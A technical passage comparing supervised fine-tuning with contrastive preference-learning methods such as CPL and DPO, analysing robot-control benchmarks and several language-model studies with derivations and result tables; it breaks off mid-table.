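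The argument changes if SFT counts each winner only once. In the dense dataset, every segment except the worst wins at least one of its 2,499 comparisons, so the "preferred" data would include nearly every segment and SFT would amount to plain cloning. Hejna and colleagues don't state which version they used, but they drew each training batch as a set of comparisons, with the same batch size for all methods, which suggests that segments with more wins appeared more often. If each winner did count only once, the match between the dense and sparse results would be even stronger evidence against SFT, because selecting winners in the sparse dataset would have been no better than cloning nearly everything in the dense one.

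On average, SFT with dense labels succeeded 7.7 percentage points more often than the recordings, with gains ranging from 2.5 points on Drawer Open to 11.3 on Bin Picking. Some of this improvement probably comes from cloning itself, which tends to average out the random noise in the recorded actions, so even a policy cloned on all the recordings may do better than the one that made them. The rest is consistent with the earlier calculation for segments of length 64, where selecting winners raised the share of good actions from 50% to only about 53.5%, though the comparison is loose because success rates aren't shares of good actions.

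SFT also beat cloning the top 10% of episodes on all six tasks, which is more surprising because that filter is much stricter. But keeping the top 5% did about as well as keeping the top 10%, with means of 48.6% and 48.2%, so the filter's strictness can't have been the main constraint.

One reason is that dilution also affects strict filters. If good and bad actions are again equally common and independent, about 55.5% of the actions in the top 10% of 250-step episodes are good. This is only slightly more than pairwise selection gives with 64-step segments, even though the filter discards 90% of the data.

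Another likely reason is that total reward depends on luck. Each episode starts with the arm and the goal in random positions, so some episodes earn a high reward because the goal is nearby. Regret corrects for this by subtracting the value of the starting state. The SFT baseline also had the advantage of being trained on all the segments before it specialised.

### How CPL gets further from the recordings

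For continuous actions, the policy in these experiments outputs a single action, and its log-probability for a recorded action is minus the squared distance between the two actions. This makes it possible to estimate how far each method moves the policy.

Take one state in which the average recorded action is $m$. Suppose the winners' average action is $m + \delta$ and the losers' is $m - \delta$. SFT minimises the squared distance to the winners' actions, so its output is $m + \delta$. CPL also pushes the output away from the losers' actions. Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected segment's log-probability by $\lambda = 0.5$ to weaken this push. If every pair has the same weight in training, the output $u$ minimises

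$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u - a^+)^2\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[(u - a^-)^2\big]$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$u = m + \frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\delta$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ this is $m + 3\delta$, so CPL moves the policy three times as far from the average recording as SFT does. At $\lambda = 0$ the two methods have the same solution, and at $\lambda = 1$ there is no minimum, because the loss keeps falling as the output moves away from the losers' actions. The formula assumes fixed pair weights, although they change during training, but it explains how CPL can produce actions better than a typical winner's. For example, if winning segments push the drawer handle slightly harder than losing ones, CPL learns to push harder than the winning segments do.

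This helps when $\delta$ points in the right direction. If $\delta$ mostly reflects labelling errors or chance differences between segments, CPL triples that error too.

### Where the lead shrinks

With position observations, CPL's average lead over P-IQL was 10.4 points with dense labels and 4.8 with sparse labels. With images, the leads were 3.1 and 0.5 points, and P-IQL did better on four of the six tasks in the sparse dataset. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the random image shifts used in training help P-IQL to learn values. SFT gained only about two points from the switch to images, so it remained 8 to 11 points behind P-IQL and more than 11 behind CPL.

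The two stronger methods, P-IQL and CPL, also responded differently to dense and sparse comparisons. With position observations, P-IQL scored about seven points higher on the sparse dataset than on the dense one, presumably because it could learn from eight times as many segments. CPL did nearly as well on 2,500 densely compared segments as on 20,000 sparsely compared ones. In a separate test with 5,000 segments, more comparisons per segment improved CPL's results on every task except Plate Slide.

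CPL takes less compute to train than P-IQL. On a single graphics card, 200,000 training steps from images took 10.2 hours with CPL and 16.5 hours with P-IQL. CPL trained 2.1 million parameters, while P-IQL trained 9.6 million because it uses extra networks. This difference disappears after training, since only the policy controls the robot. SFT needs only the policy and the preferred segments, so it should take no more compute than CPL. It also needs less memory for long segments because it can process their steps separately. CPL has to add up log-probabilities over both segments in a comparison before it can calculate the loss, so a batch of 96 comparisons requires processing 12,288 states at once.

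The labels favoured CPL in one respect, because the program chose segments by regret, as CPL assumes annotators do. The comparison still has value, since regret labels also give P-IQL a reward function that is easy to optimise. But it doesn't show how CPL would compare with SFT if annotators judged by partial return or made frequent mistakes. The dense labels are also unusually consistent because they amount to a single ranking of all the segments.

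Even this program's labels were imperfect. Hejna and colleagues found that several ways of estimating regret, which should agree in theory, often disagreed. They chose the one that usually agreed best with the others. They also modified MetaWorld to get good labels, for example by letting the policy observe the goal, which the standard version hides.

Another limitation is that the success rates come from the best point in training. The researchers tested each policy every 5,000 steps (2,500 for images), averaged the results over eight neighbouring checkpoints and all the random seeds, and reported the highest average. They did this because supervised methods such as CPL can overfit if trained too long, while P-IQL takes longer to peak. This is a reasonable way to compare what the methods can achieve, but the figures are somewhat optimistic for offline use, because a developer who can't test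 the robot during training wouldn't know when to stop.

Cho and colleagues later reran CPL with the original code and data. Their means were 64.0% with dense labels and 61.9% with sparse ones, compared with 66.6% and 67.9% in the preprint. Most tasks were close to the original results, but Plate Slide fell from 61.1% to 45.3% with dense labels and from 56.4% to 41.1% with sparse ones. With sparse labels, the new mean is slightly below the 63.1% originally reported for P-IQL but still more than ten points above the original SFT result. CPL's advantage over SFT therefore looks more secure than its advantage over P-IQL, at least on these recordings.

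### The order changes on new recordings

The results are very different on recordings that Cho and colleagues made themselves. They used the same six tasks and trained SFT, P-IQL, CPL and their own method, Policy-labeled Preference Learning (PPL), on identical labels. PPL uses a contrastive loss like CPL's but also accounts for which policy produced each segment. One set of recordings came from policies with a success rate of about 50%, and a mixed set added recordings from policies with a success rate of about 20%.

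These six-task means are again simple averages of the reported success rates:

| Recordings and labels | SFT | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% policies, dense | 58.4 | 62.7 | 50.9 | 68.2 |
| 50% policies, sparse | 55.4 | 68.7 | 51.1 | 71.7 |
| Mixed, dense | 42.7 | 52.3 | 34.1 | 57.5 |
| Mixed, sparse | 44.0 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 66.2 |

SFT beat CPL in all four settings. CPL fell furthest behind on Bin Picking with mixed recordings and dense labels, where it succeeded 1.2% of the time and SFT 18.5%. Individual SFT runs varied widely on that task, but SFT still leads by about 4 to 7 percentage points in every setting when Bin Picking is left out.

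Cho and colleagues attribute CPL's weakness to the missing policy labels, which should matter most when poor policies made the recordings. This is probably not the whole explanation, because mixing in worse policies should then have hurt CPL much more than SFT, and it hurt both about equally. With dense labels, CPL dropped 16.8 points and SFT 15.7. With sparse labels, CPL dropped 10.8 and SFT 11.4. CPL was already behind SFT on the recordings from the 50% policies, before the worse ones were added.

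Noisy labels are probably part of the reason. Hejna and colleagues added all the recordings to the training data of the program that judged the segments, so that its value estimates would be accurate for them. Cho and colleagues skipped this step and acknowledge that their labels may be noisier. When a label is wrong, both methods train the policy to imitate the worse segment, but CPL is hurt more because it also pushes the policy away from the better one.

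The original code also ended each recording once the arm had completed its task, while Cho and colleagues kept the rest of the episode. An arm that opens a drawer at step 100 may then spend 150 steps doing nothing important. Two segments from this period both have almost no regret, so small errors in the value estimates can decide which one is labelled as preferred. Copying the preferred segment is harmless, but a contrastive loss trains the policy on the difference between the two. Cho and colleagues don't test this explanation separately.

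Some of the gap may come from the training setup. For their new recordings, Cho and colleagues list a smaller network than the original and no dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting). Hejna and colleagues had found that dropout helped all their methods. CPL may have suffered more than SFT without it, in which case these results understate what CPL can do.

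A contrastive loss can work on these recordings, since PPL had the highest mean in every setting with about 6% of P-IQL's parameters. But on the original CPL recordings, PPL averaged 65.0% with dense labels and 63.1% with sparse ones, only about a point more than the rerun of CPL. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on the data, and it also depends on knowing the behaviour policy. When the researchers assumed that each segment came from a policy certain to take the recorded actions, instead of using the true policy labels, performance dropped slightly on recordings from the 50% policies and substantially on the mixed ones.

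A method can also follow the labels without completing the task. On Door Open, PPL earned the highest reward but had a relatively low success rate, which the researchers attribute to a poorly designed reward. Since the regret labels come from that reward, following them more closely doesn't always raise the success rate. P-IQL succeeded more often than PPL on this task in all four settings.

### Human preferences on walking robots

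Hejna and colleagues also tested CPL on human preferences for two simulated robots, Hopper and the two-legged Walker, using recordings from D4RL, a standard benchmark for offline reinforcement learning. The "medium-expert" datasets combine recordings from a partly trained policy and an expert one, while the "medium-replay" datasets contain everything a policy did while training to a medium level. Each medium-expert dataset had only 100 human preferences and each medium-replay dataset had 500, so CPL relied on extra pairs labelled by a preference predictor.

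They didn't include an SFT baseline. The closest substitutes are the behaviour cloning scores, with 100 again roughly expert level, that Kostrikov and colleagues list for the same recordings. Preference Transformer, another reward-based method, fits its reward with a transformer and then trains the policy with IQL.

| Recordings | Cloning all | Cloning the top 10% | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
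|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 107.5 | 109.0 | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 26.0 | 62.5 | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 52.5 | 110.9 | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 18.1 | 75.9 | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

Of the preference methods, CPL scored highest on Hopper medium-expert, by about 20 points, and lowest on Walker medium-replay, more than 23 points behind both reward-based methods. It was level with Preference Transformer on Walker medium-expert. The differences on Hopper medium-replay were small compared with the variation between runs, which was 20.6 points for P-IQL.

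Hejna and colleagues suspect that CPL did badly on Walker medium-replay because the preferences there don't follow the regret model. They learned that a single person had provided the preferences using rules planned in advance. Another possible explanation is that the replay data come from many policies of different quality, and a value function can combine useful parts of different episodes, as in the maze example. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

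CPL scores within four points of cloning the top 10% of recordings on three of the four datasets, so good results on these datasets don't require much more than identifying the best recordings. The close scores don't show that the methods are equivalent, because the cloning baseline uses true rewards while CPL had only human choices, and the scores come from separate experiments with different rules for choosing a checkpoint. SFT on preferred segments filters less strictly than top-10% cloning, so it would probably struggle on Hopper medium-replay, where cloning everything scores only 18.1.

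### When a benchmark barely needs the reward

We can't learn much about any preference method from Walker medium-expert, because cloning every recording reaches expert level, with a score of 107.5, without using any preferences. P-IQL scored lower, so fitting a reward seems to have done some harm.

The same problem can make a reward-based method look good when its reward is useless. If the fitted reward is zero everywhere, all the values in IQL are also zero, so every recorded action has an advantage of zero and a weight of 1, and the final step is ordinary cloning. On Walker medium-expert, this would score near 107.5, and a researcher might conclude that the reward model had learned what people want.

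Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that offline algorithms often learned good policies on many benchmark datasets even when the researchers set all rewards to zero or reversed their signs. This happens because the algorithms are pessimistic about behaviour outside the recordings, which strongly favours staying close to the recorded behaviour. If most of that behaviour is good, staying close to it produces good behaviour whatever the reward.

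Episodes that end early add to the effect. When Hopper falls, the episode stops and the robot collects no more reward. With a constant reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, hopping forever gives a discounted return of 100, while falling after 50 steps gives about 39. The robot therefore learns to stay upright, which is a large part of the task, even from a reward that contains no information about walking.

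Preferences can matter more on MetaWorld, where the original recordings succeed only 43.6% of the time and SFT reaches about 51%. A simple control for any of these benchmarks is to shuffle the preference labels and retrain. On Walker medium-expert, SFT would then copy a random half of the compared segments, and with enough segments its score should stay close to the score from cloning all the data.

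## Direct comparisons in language models

In the robot experiments, the policies learned only from the recordings. A language model developer usually starts with a model that can already do the task, and often trains it on responses that other models wrote. If those responses are worse than the model's own, imitating them can make the model worse, even when the annotators always choose the better response in each pair.

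Suppose a starting model takes the good action 60% of the time, but the pairs come from the behaviour policy in the 10% example. With Bradley-Terry labels and a reward gap of 2, SFT on preferred segments converges to taking the good action 17% of the time, because its optimum doesn't depend on the starting model. DPO at $\beta = 1$, with the starting model as its reference, multiplies the odds of the good action by 7.4 and reaches 92%. Real training runs stop short of both optima, but SFT should still make the good action less likely, while DPO should make it more likely.

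### Training on responses worse than the model's own

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found this pattern in Meta's Llama 3 models. They took UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with responses from many models, and removed every response from a model rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between chatbots. In the remaining pairs, the chosen response was better than the rejected one but came from a weaker model than the ones they would train. They trained Llama models on the chosen responses with SFT and on the pairs with DPO.

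These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where higher scores are better:

| Benchmark | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on the same pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 71.8 | 65.7 | 72.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 43.0 | 34.6 | 43.9 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 83.7 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.9 | 8.9 | 26.3 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 78.2 | 59.9 | 81.1 |
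| BigBenchHard (reasoning) | 72.7 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 55.1 | 49.1 | 56.2 |
| HumanEval+ (coding) | 81.6 | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Mean | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

SFT lowered every score, while DPO raised six of the eight. The 3B model went from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and to 59.0 with DPO. Most of the difference between the methods comes from the drop under SFT, since DPO improved the 8B model by only 0.6 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that imitating weak responses hurts performance than that contrasting them improves it.

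In a second test, the model wrote the chosen responses itself, so they were exactly as good as what it already produced. The 8B model answered 50,000 prompts, always taking its most likely next token, and a 3B model from the same family answered the same prompts. Using DPO to train the 8B model to prefer its own answers over the 3B model's raised its mean score from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered the score to 63.2, so the small gain probably wasn't a general effect of running DPO.

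SFT on the model's own answers lowered the mean to 62.7. Training on random samples from the model would, on average, leave it unchanged, but these answers consisted of its most likely tokens, and training on those makes the model give them even higher probability. Geng and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to these answers at the expense of broader abilities.

### A direction without a stopping point

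Response quality is hard to measure, so Geng and colleagues also ran an experiment that used the number of bold section headings in a response as a stand-in for its quality. They built training responses with different numbers of headings. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
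| SFT on responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both responses | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings reduced the number of headings, because the model already wrote more than three. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three headings and the other had two increased the number to 81.1, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. The reversed and equal pairs rule out the possibility that DPO adds headings regardless of the data.

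Comparing three headings with two teaches the model that more headings are better, but not how many are enough. An annotator who prefers three headings to two might also prefer five to eighty. Under the experiment's definition of quality, 81.1 headings is a great success, but nobody would want to read the result. The mechanism that lets a model surpass its training data can also push it past the point where the preference still holds.

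The earlier formula for continuous actions gives a rough idea of why this happens. If preferred responses have 3 headings and rejected ones have 2, the average is 2.5 and $\delta$ is 0.5. A loss that gives the rejected segment half weight, as CPL did in the robot experiments, would have its minimum at 2.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 4 headings. DPO weights both responses equally, and the formula has no minimum when the weights are equal. The analogy is loose, because DPO's pair weights shrink as the margin grows and a language model doesn't choose a number of headings in advance.

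SFT can also overshoot. Training on nine headings produced 24.6, possibly because the model writes one token at a time, with no total fixed in advance. If it learns to start headings more often but sometimes continues past the point where the training responses ended, it can produce a long run of them. Still, SFT moved the model towards the number in the data in all three cases, while DPO moved it away from both numbers in its pairs.

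### How two weak teachers can improve a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove that a similar effect can occur in logistic regression, a much simpler model. Each input $x$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, and its correct label is 1 if it lies on one side of a flat boundary and 0 otherwise. A vector $\theta^*$ perpendicular to the boundary represents the correct classifier. Every other classifier also has a vector, and its error rate is the angle between that vector and $\theta^*$ divided by 180°. For example, a classifier with 80% accuracy is 36° from $\theta^*$.

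The student has vector $\theta_0$. A better teacher $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen label for each input and a worse teacher $\theta_r$ supplies the rejected one, although both may be less accurate than the student. Training raises the log-probability of the chosen label $y_c$ and lowers that of the rejected label $y_r$. The two updates are

$$(y_c - p)\,x \quad\text{and}\quad -(y_r - p)\,x$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to label 1. Their sum is $(y_c - y_r)\,x$, so the student's own prediction cancels and only inputs on which the teachers disagree have any effect. Averaged over all inputs, the update is proportional to

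$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the angles that the student and the two teachers make with $\theta^*$. The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better, however bad both of them are. The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. These do harm if they point the same way as the student's errors, so the theorem requires that

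$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle \theta_0^{\perp}, v^{\perp}\rangle \;>\; 0$$

where $\theta_0^{\perp}$ and $v^{\perp}$ are the parts of the student's vector (scaled to length 1) and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the second term is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs meet the condition once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. With a suitable learning rate and number of steps, the student then improves with high probability.

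The guaranteed improvement can be tiny, though. Suppose there are a very large number of dimensions and the errors of the student and both teachers are unrelated. In this example, which is a calculation and not a result from the paper, following the average update raises the student's accuracy from 80% to at most 80.2%. If training continues, its accuracy falls towards 57%, below that of either teacher, because the accumulated errors outweigh what the student knew. SFT on the better teacher's labels would bring the student to 70%.

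The student can do much better, reaching about 87%, if the teachers' errors point in the same direction, still unrelated to the student's, because most of those errors then cancel in $v$. This may be a reason to take both responses from the same family of models, as Geng and colleagues often did, though real models don't fit the assumptions closely. The theorem also doesn't directly cover DPO, because it uses a simplified loss in which a pair's weight never shrinks and there is no reference policy.

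### Replacing strong data in a full training recipe

The weak-pair method also worked at a practical scale. Tülu 3 is a set of openly documented language models whose preference data come from models with up to 72 billion parameters, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8B starting model but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They assumed that the larger model's response was better instead of using a judge. In a check, this assumption matched GPT-4o's judgements 80.5% of the time.

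The starting model averaged 57.2 over eleven benchmarks. DPO on the weak pairs raised this to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Even pairs from the 1.5B and 0.5B teachers, the better of which averaged only 45.8, raised the score to 59.3.

The teacher, Qwen 2.5 3B, is weak on average but has some large strengths. It scores 63.1 on MATH, compared with 31.2 for the starting model, so the student's rise to 42.6 isn't a case of learning from worse answers. Instruction following is a cleaner example of that, since the teacher scores 64.0 on IFEval and the student rose from 71.3 to 78.6.

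The researchers then trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap in grades between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets made the student model worse. Both took their chosen responses from the 72B model and their rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model, so even the rejected responses were much better than the student's own. In these runs, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell, an example of likelihood displacement.

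SFT on the same responses helped only if they came from a model stronger than the student, and helped more the stronger that model was. DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model gave a bigger gain than SFT on responses from the 72B model. But the starting model had already been trained with SFT on strong responses, which left less for it to learn from further SFT. The comparison also favours DPO because, for each source of chosen responses, the researchers reported the best-scoring pairing.

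The difference between two models can include behaviour the developer doesn't want. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to talk into answering harmful requests than the 1.5B model. After DPO on pairs of their responses, the student's average score for resisting such attempts fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the training prompts may be partly responsible. Geng and colleagues suspect that the extra loss came from the pairs, because the preferred responses came from the model that was worse at resisting these attempts.

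### When the chosen responses come from a better model

The Olmo 3 team ran the same comparison with much stronger chosen responses while developing Olmo 3 Think, an open model that reasons at length before answering. The chosen responses came from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, and the rejected ones came from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. A checkpoint that had already been through SFT averaged 70.3. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered this to 64.5, and DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.9.

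The developers conjecture that the model was close to the limit of what it could learn by imitation, but that would explain a plateau better than a fall of almost six points. Low quality in the chosen responses doesn't explain the fall either, at least as measured by benchmarks, because the model that wrote them scores 83.2. The new responses may use a different style of reasoning from the earlier training data, much of which came from other models. A short second round of SFT could then disrupt the old style without fully establishing the new one. The learning rate could also matter.

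The DPO stage lowered some of the released 7B model's scores. MATH fell from 94.4 to 92.4, and two tests of instruction following also fell, IFEval from 77.9 to 75.9 and IFBench from 30.0 to 28.3. The gains were larger on harder problems. Scores rose from 57.6 to 62.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 67.8 to 75.1 on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench.

### Chosen quality or contrast

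Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, come to a different view of what drives the gains. They argue that DPO mostly depends on the quality of the chosen responses and that the rejected ones matter much less. Their argument starts from a formula for DPO's optimum. If the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, then

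$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The formula requires no assumption about how annotators choose, but it does assume independence, which holds only approximately when an annotator has picked the winner from each pair. In the 10% example with $\beta = 1$, the formula gives 41% for the good action, while the exact answer is 45%.

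If the rejected responses come from the reference policy and $\beta$ is 1, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, so DPO's optimum is the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues conclude that one can't reasonably expect a model to become much better than the responses it learns to prefer, but their formula doesn't support this in general. Suppose good responses make up 40% of the chosen ones, 20% of the rejected ones and 60% of what the reference policy writes. At $\beta = 1$, the formula gives a policy that writes good responses 80% of the time, a higher share than in any of the three. Smaller values of $\beta$, such as the 0.03 to 0.1 that Pan and colleagues describe as common, raise that share further. The formula is therefore compatible with Geng and colleagues' results.

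The evidence is harder to reconcile with another of their theorems, that DPO doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. In the three-action example, the probability of an unseen action fell from 0.25 to 0.20 after one step, just because probabilities have to sum to 1. Neural networks also generalise from one response to others. One model learned to write 81 headings even though no response in its training pairs had that many.

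#### When DPO becomes SFT

The two methods are most closely linked in a setting that Pan and colleagues call online DPO, where the chosen responses stay fixed but the policy keeps generating new rejected responses as it trains. If $\beta$ is small, the weight $w_\theta$ in DPO's gradient is close to 1/2 for every pair. The average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own samples is zero, because raising the probability of some responses lowers the probability of others by the same total. The term for the rejected response therefore vanishes on average, leaving $\beta/2$ times the SFT gradient on the chosen responses. The next term in the small-$\beta$ approximation is a weak penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

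This doesn't make ordinary offline DPO a form of SFT. If the rejected responses come from a fixed set of other models, their average gradient isn't zero and training pushes the policy away from them. The approximation also requires $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios to be small. A small $\beta$ doesn't guarantee this, because the difference starts at zero but can become large for long responses.

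Pan and colleagues tested the prediction on the same Tülu 3 starting model as Geng and colleagues. They used a reward model to rank several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and took the best one as the chosen response. The last column below comes from their separate offline DPO experiment, which used the same chosen responses and the worst-ranked response to each prompt as the rejected one.

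| Benchmark | Before training | SFT on best responses | Online DPO | Offline DPO, best over worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 36.5 |
| MMLU | 62.1 | 61.6 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| IFEval | 74.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.8 | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.4 |

SFT and online DPO gave similar results, as the theorem predicts. SFT also produced most of the improvement in chat quality, so it can be very effective when the chosen responses are good. But offline DPO did better than SFT on all five benchmarks, by 3 to 5 points on three of them. Training on the contrast between the best response and a poor one seems to have improved results beyond what imitating the best response achieved.

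#### Where the two accounts disagree

Some of Pan and colleagues' evidence for the importance of the chosen response's quality mixes two effects. When they improved the chosen response and kept the worst response as the rejected one, the AlpacaEval score rose from 25.8 to 36.5, but the quality gap between the two responses also grew. In a later experiment that separates these effects better, raising the quality of the chosen responses at a roughly constant gap added 7.1 or 8.7 points on AlpacaEval, while widening the gap with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 or 1.4.

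Geng and colleagues also found that widening the gap stops helping after a certain point. If all of Pan and colleagues' gaps were past that point, the small effect of the gap is compatible with both accounts. The two papers do disagree about the quality of the chosen responses. Geng and colleagues found that it made little difference once the chosen responses were about as good as the student's own, whereas Pan and colleagues found large gains from improving it.

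The choice of benchmark may be part of the explanation. The gains of 7.1 and 8.7 points were on a test of chat quality, while those on MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K were between 0.7 and 3.1 points. Geng and colleagues averaged over eleven benchmarks, only one of which was AlpacaEval. Pan and colleagues' lower-quality responses may also have been worse than the student's own, and Geng and colleagues found that quality does matter in that range. The two studies graded responses on different scales, so their results can't show whether this was the case.

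Pan and colleagues found that even low-quality chosen responses were useful when paired with the worst responses. On UltraFeedback, training on these pairs raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7 to 25.8 and improved every other benchmark score except MMLU, which fell by 0.7 points. Better chosen responses are still preferable when a developer can get them.

### When SFT does most of the work

Preference training can only teach differences that the pairs contain. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied this by tracking the positions Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. They asked the models 550 questions at many points in training and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

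SFT quickly changed a 3B Llama model's answers on immigration. Training it on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model instead on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of instructions and responses, mainly made its answers more supportive. The datasets differ in the same way. 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca ones are supportive.

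The researchers then trained the models on standard preference data with DPO, PPO and SimPO (a contrastive loss that has no reference policy and divides each log-probability by the response's length). Most shifts were small, although one reached 0.27. The preferred and rejected responses usually took the same position and differed in tone or length, so the models could learn little about values from them.

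To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive response was the preferred one, DPO raised the 3B Llama model's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15 and PPO left it unchanged. Preference training on ordinary data therefore has a weak effect on values largely because of the data, though the method also matters.

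SFT and DPO used different responses in this experiment. SFT also came first and started from models that had no training as assistants, so it had much more to change. The result is about the stages of a typical training process, in which a developer who cares about a model's values can't leave them to the preference stage. Bhatia and colleagues also point to a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar pattern for safety in Google's Gemini models.

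#### When the rejected response adds no information

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found almost no difference between the methods. They trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, using the correct label as the preferred response and the wrong label as the rejected one. SFT reached 89.87% accuracy, DPO alone 89.46%, and SFT followed by DPO 90.05%, each in a single run.

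This is what one should expect with only two possible answers. If $z$ is the logit of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, the correct label has probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the difference between the two log-probabilities is exactly $z$. The losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \log(1+e^{-z}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log(1+e^{-\beta z})$$

using the version of DPO that Feng and Yang give, which leaves out the reference policy. The two losses differ only in the factor $\beta$. Knowing the right answer already tells the model which answer is wrong, so SFT loses nothing by discarding the rejected response.

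Feng and Yang also had the model continue Shakespeare's sonnets, where a rejected continuation could in principle add information. DPO improved a measure of overlap with the original text by at most 0.28 points, about as much as the score varied between random seeds. The experiment used only 131 training poems and at most 97 different prompts for the preference pairs, so it is weak evidence about preference training on larger datasets.

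#### Code with right and wrong answers

Yin and colleagues ran a larger comparison, training six coding models with up to 7 billion parameters. They expected SFT to be enough when a program can check that a solution is right, as with correctness, security and freedom from "code smells" (signs of poor design). They expected DPO after SFT to help when a better solution might always exist, as with speed, simplicity and brevity.

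The next table gives the percentage of 500 test problems for which at least one of five attempts passed all the tests and met the criterion. The figures are simple averages over the six models.

| Criterion | Before training | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 12.3 | 16.9 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| No code smells | 10.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| Efficiency | 10.5 | 12.8 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
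| Low complexity | 4.8 | 15.1 | 9.3 | 14.1 |
| Conciseness | 8.0 | 11.6 | 9.1 | 12.0 |

For all six models, SFT was best or tied for best on correctness. Its advantage over DPO was even clearer on a separate security benchmark, where Yin and colleagues found that the average share of secure responses rose from 73.0% to 86.8% with SFT but only to 74.6% with DPO. Adding DPO after SFT brought it to 87.0%.

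The evidence for the second prediction is weaker. On efficiency, DPO after SFT beat SFT alone with four of the six models, but a large drop with one of the others pulled its average slightly below that of SFT alone. On complexity, SFT alone did better with five of the six. Among solutions that pass the tests, however, DPO after SFT gave the highest share of concise programs with every model. It seems to strengthen the preferred quality while sometimes making the code less likely to work, and most users care more about working code than about shorter programs.

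The examples used for SFT were also good. Yin and colleagues took their solutions from human programmers and from models with 32 to 34 billion parameters, and for most of the tasks they kept only solutions that passed the tests. The models they trained were much smaller and failed most of the test problems. Geng and colleagues' results suggest that SFT should help when the chosen responses are better than what the model would write itself, as they were here. This difference in quality may explain SFT's success on code better than the distinction between verifiable and open-ended tasks does, since SFT also produced most of the improvement on open-ended tasks.

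## How contrastive training fails and what an imitation term repairs

A contrastive loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the two segments in a pair. In Yin and colleagues' three-response example, a policy could therefore reach zero DPO loss while giving the preferred response a probability of only 0.2 and a response that appears in no pair 0.8. SFT rules this out because the policy's SFT loss is 1.61, well above the minimum of zero.

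The same ambiguity exists at every value of the loss. In this example, DPO at $\beta = 1$ cannot tell policies A and B apart:

| Policy | Preferred | Rejected | Not compared | DPO loss | SFT loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
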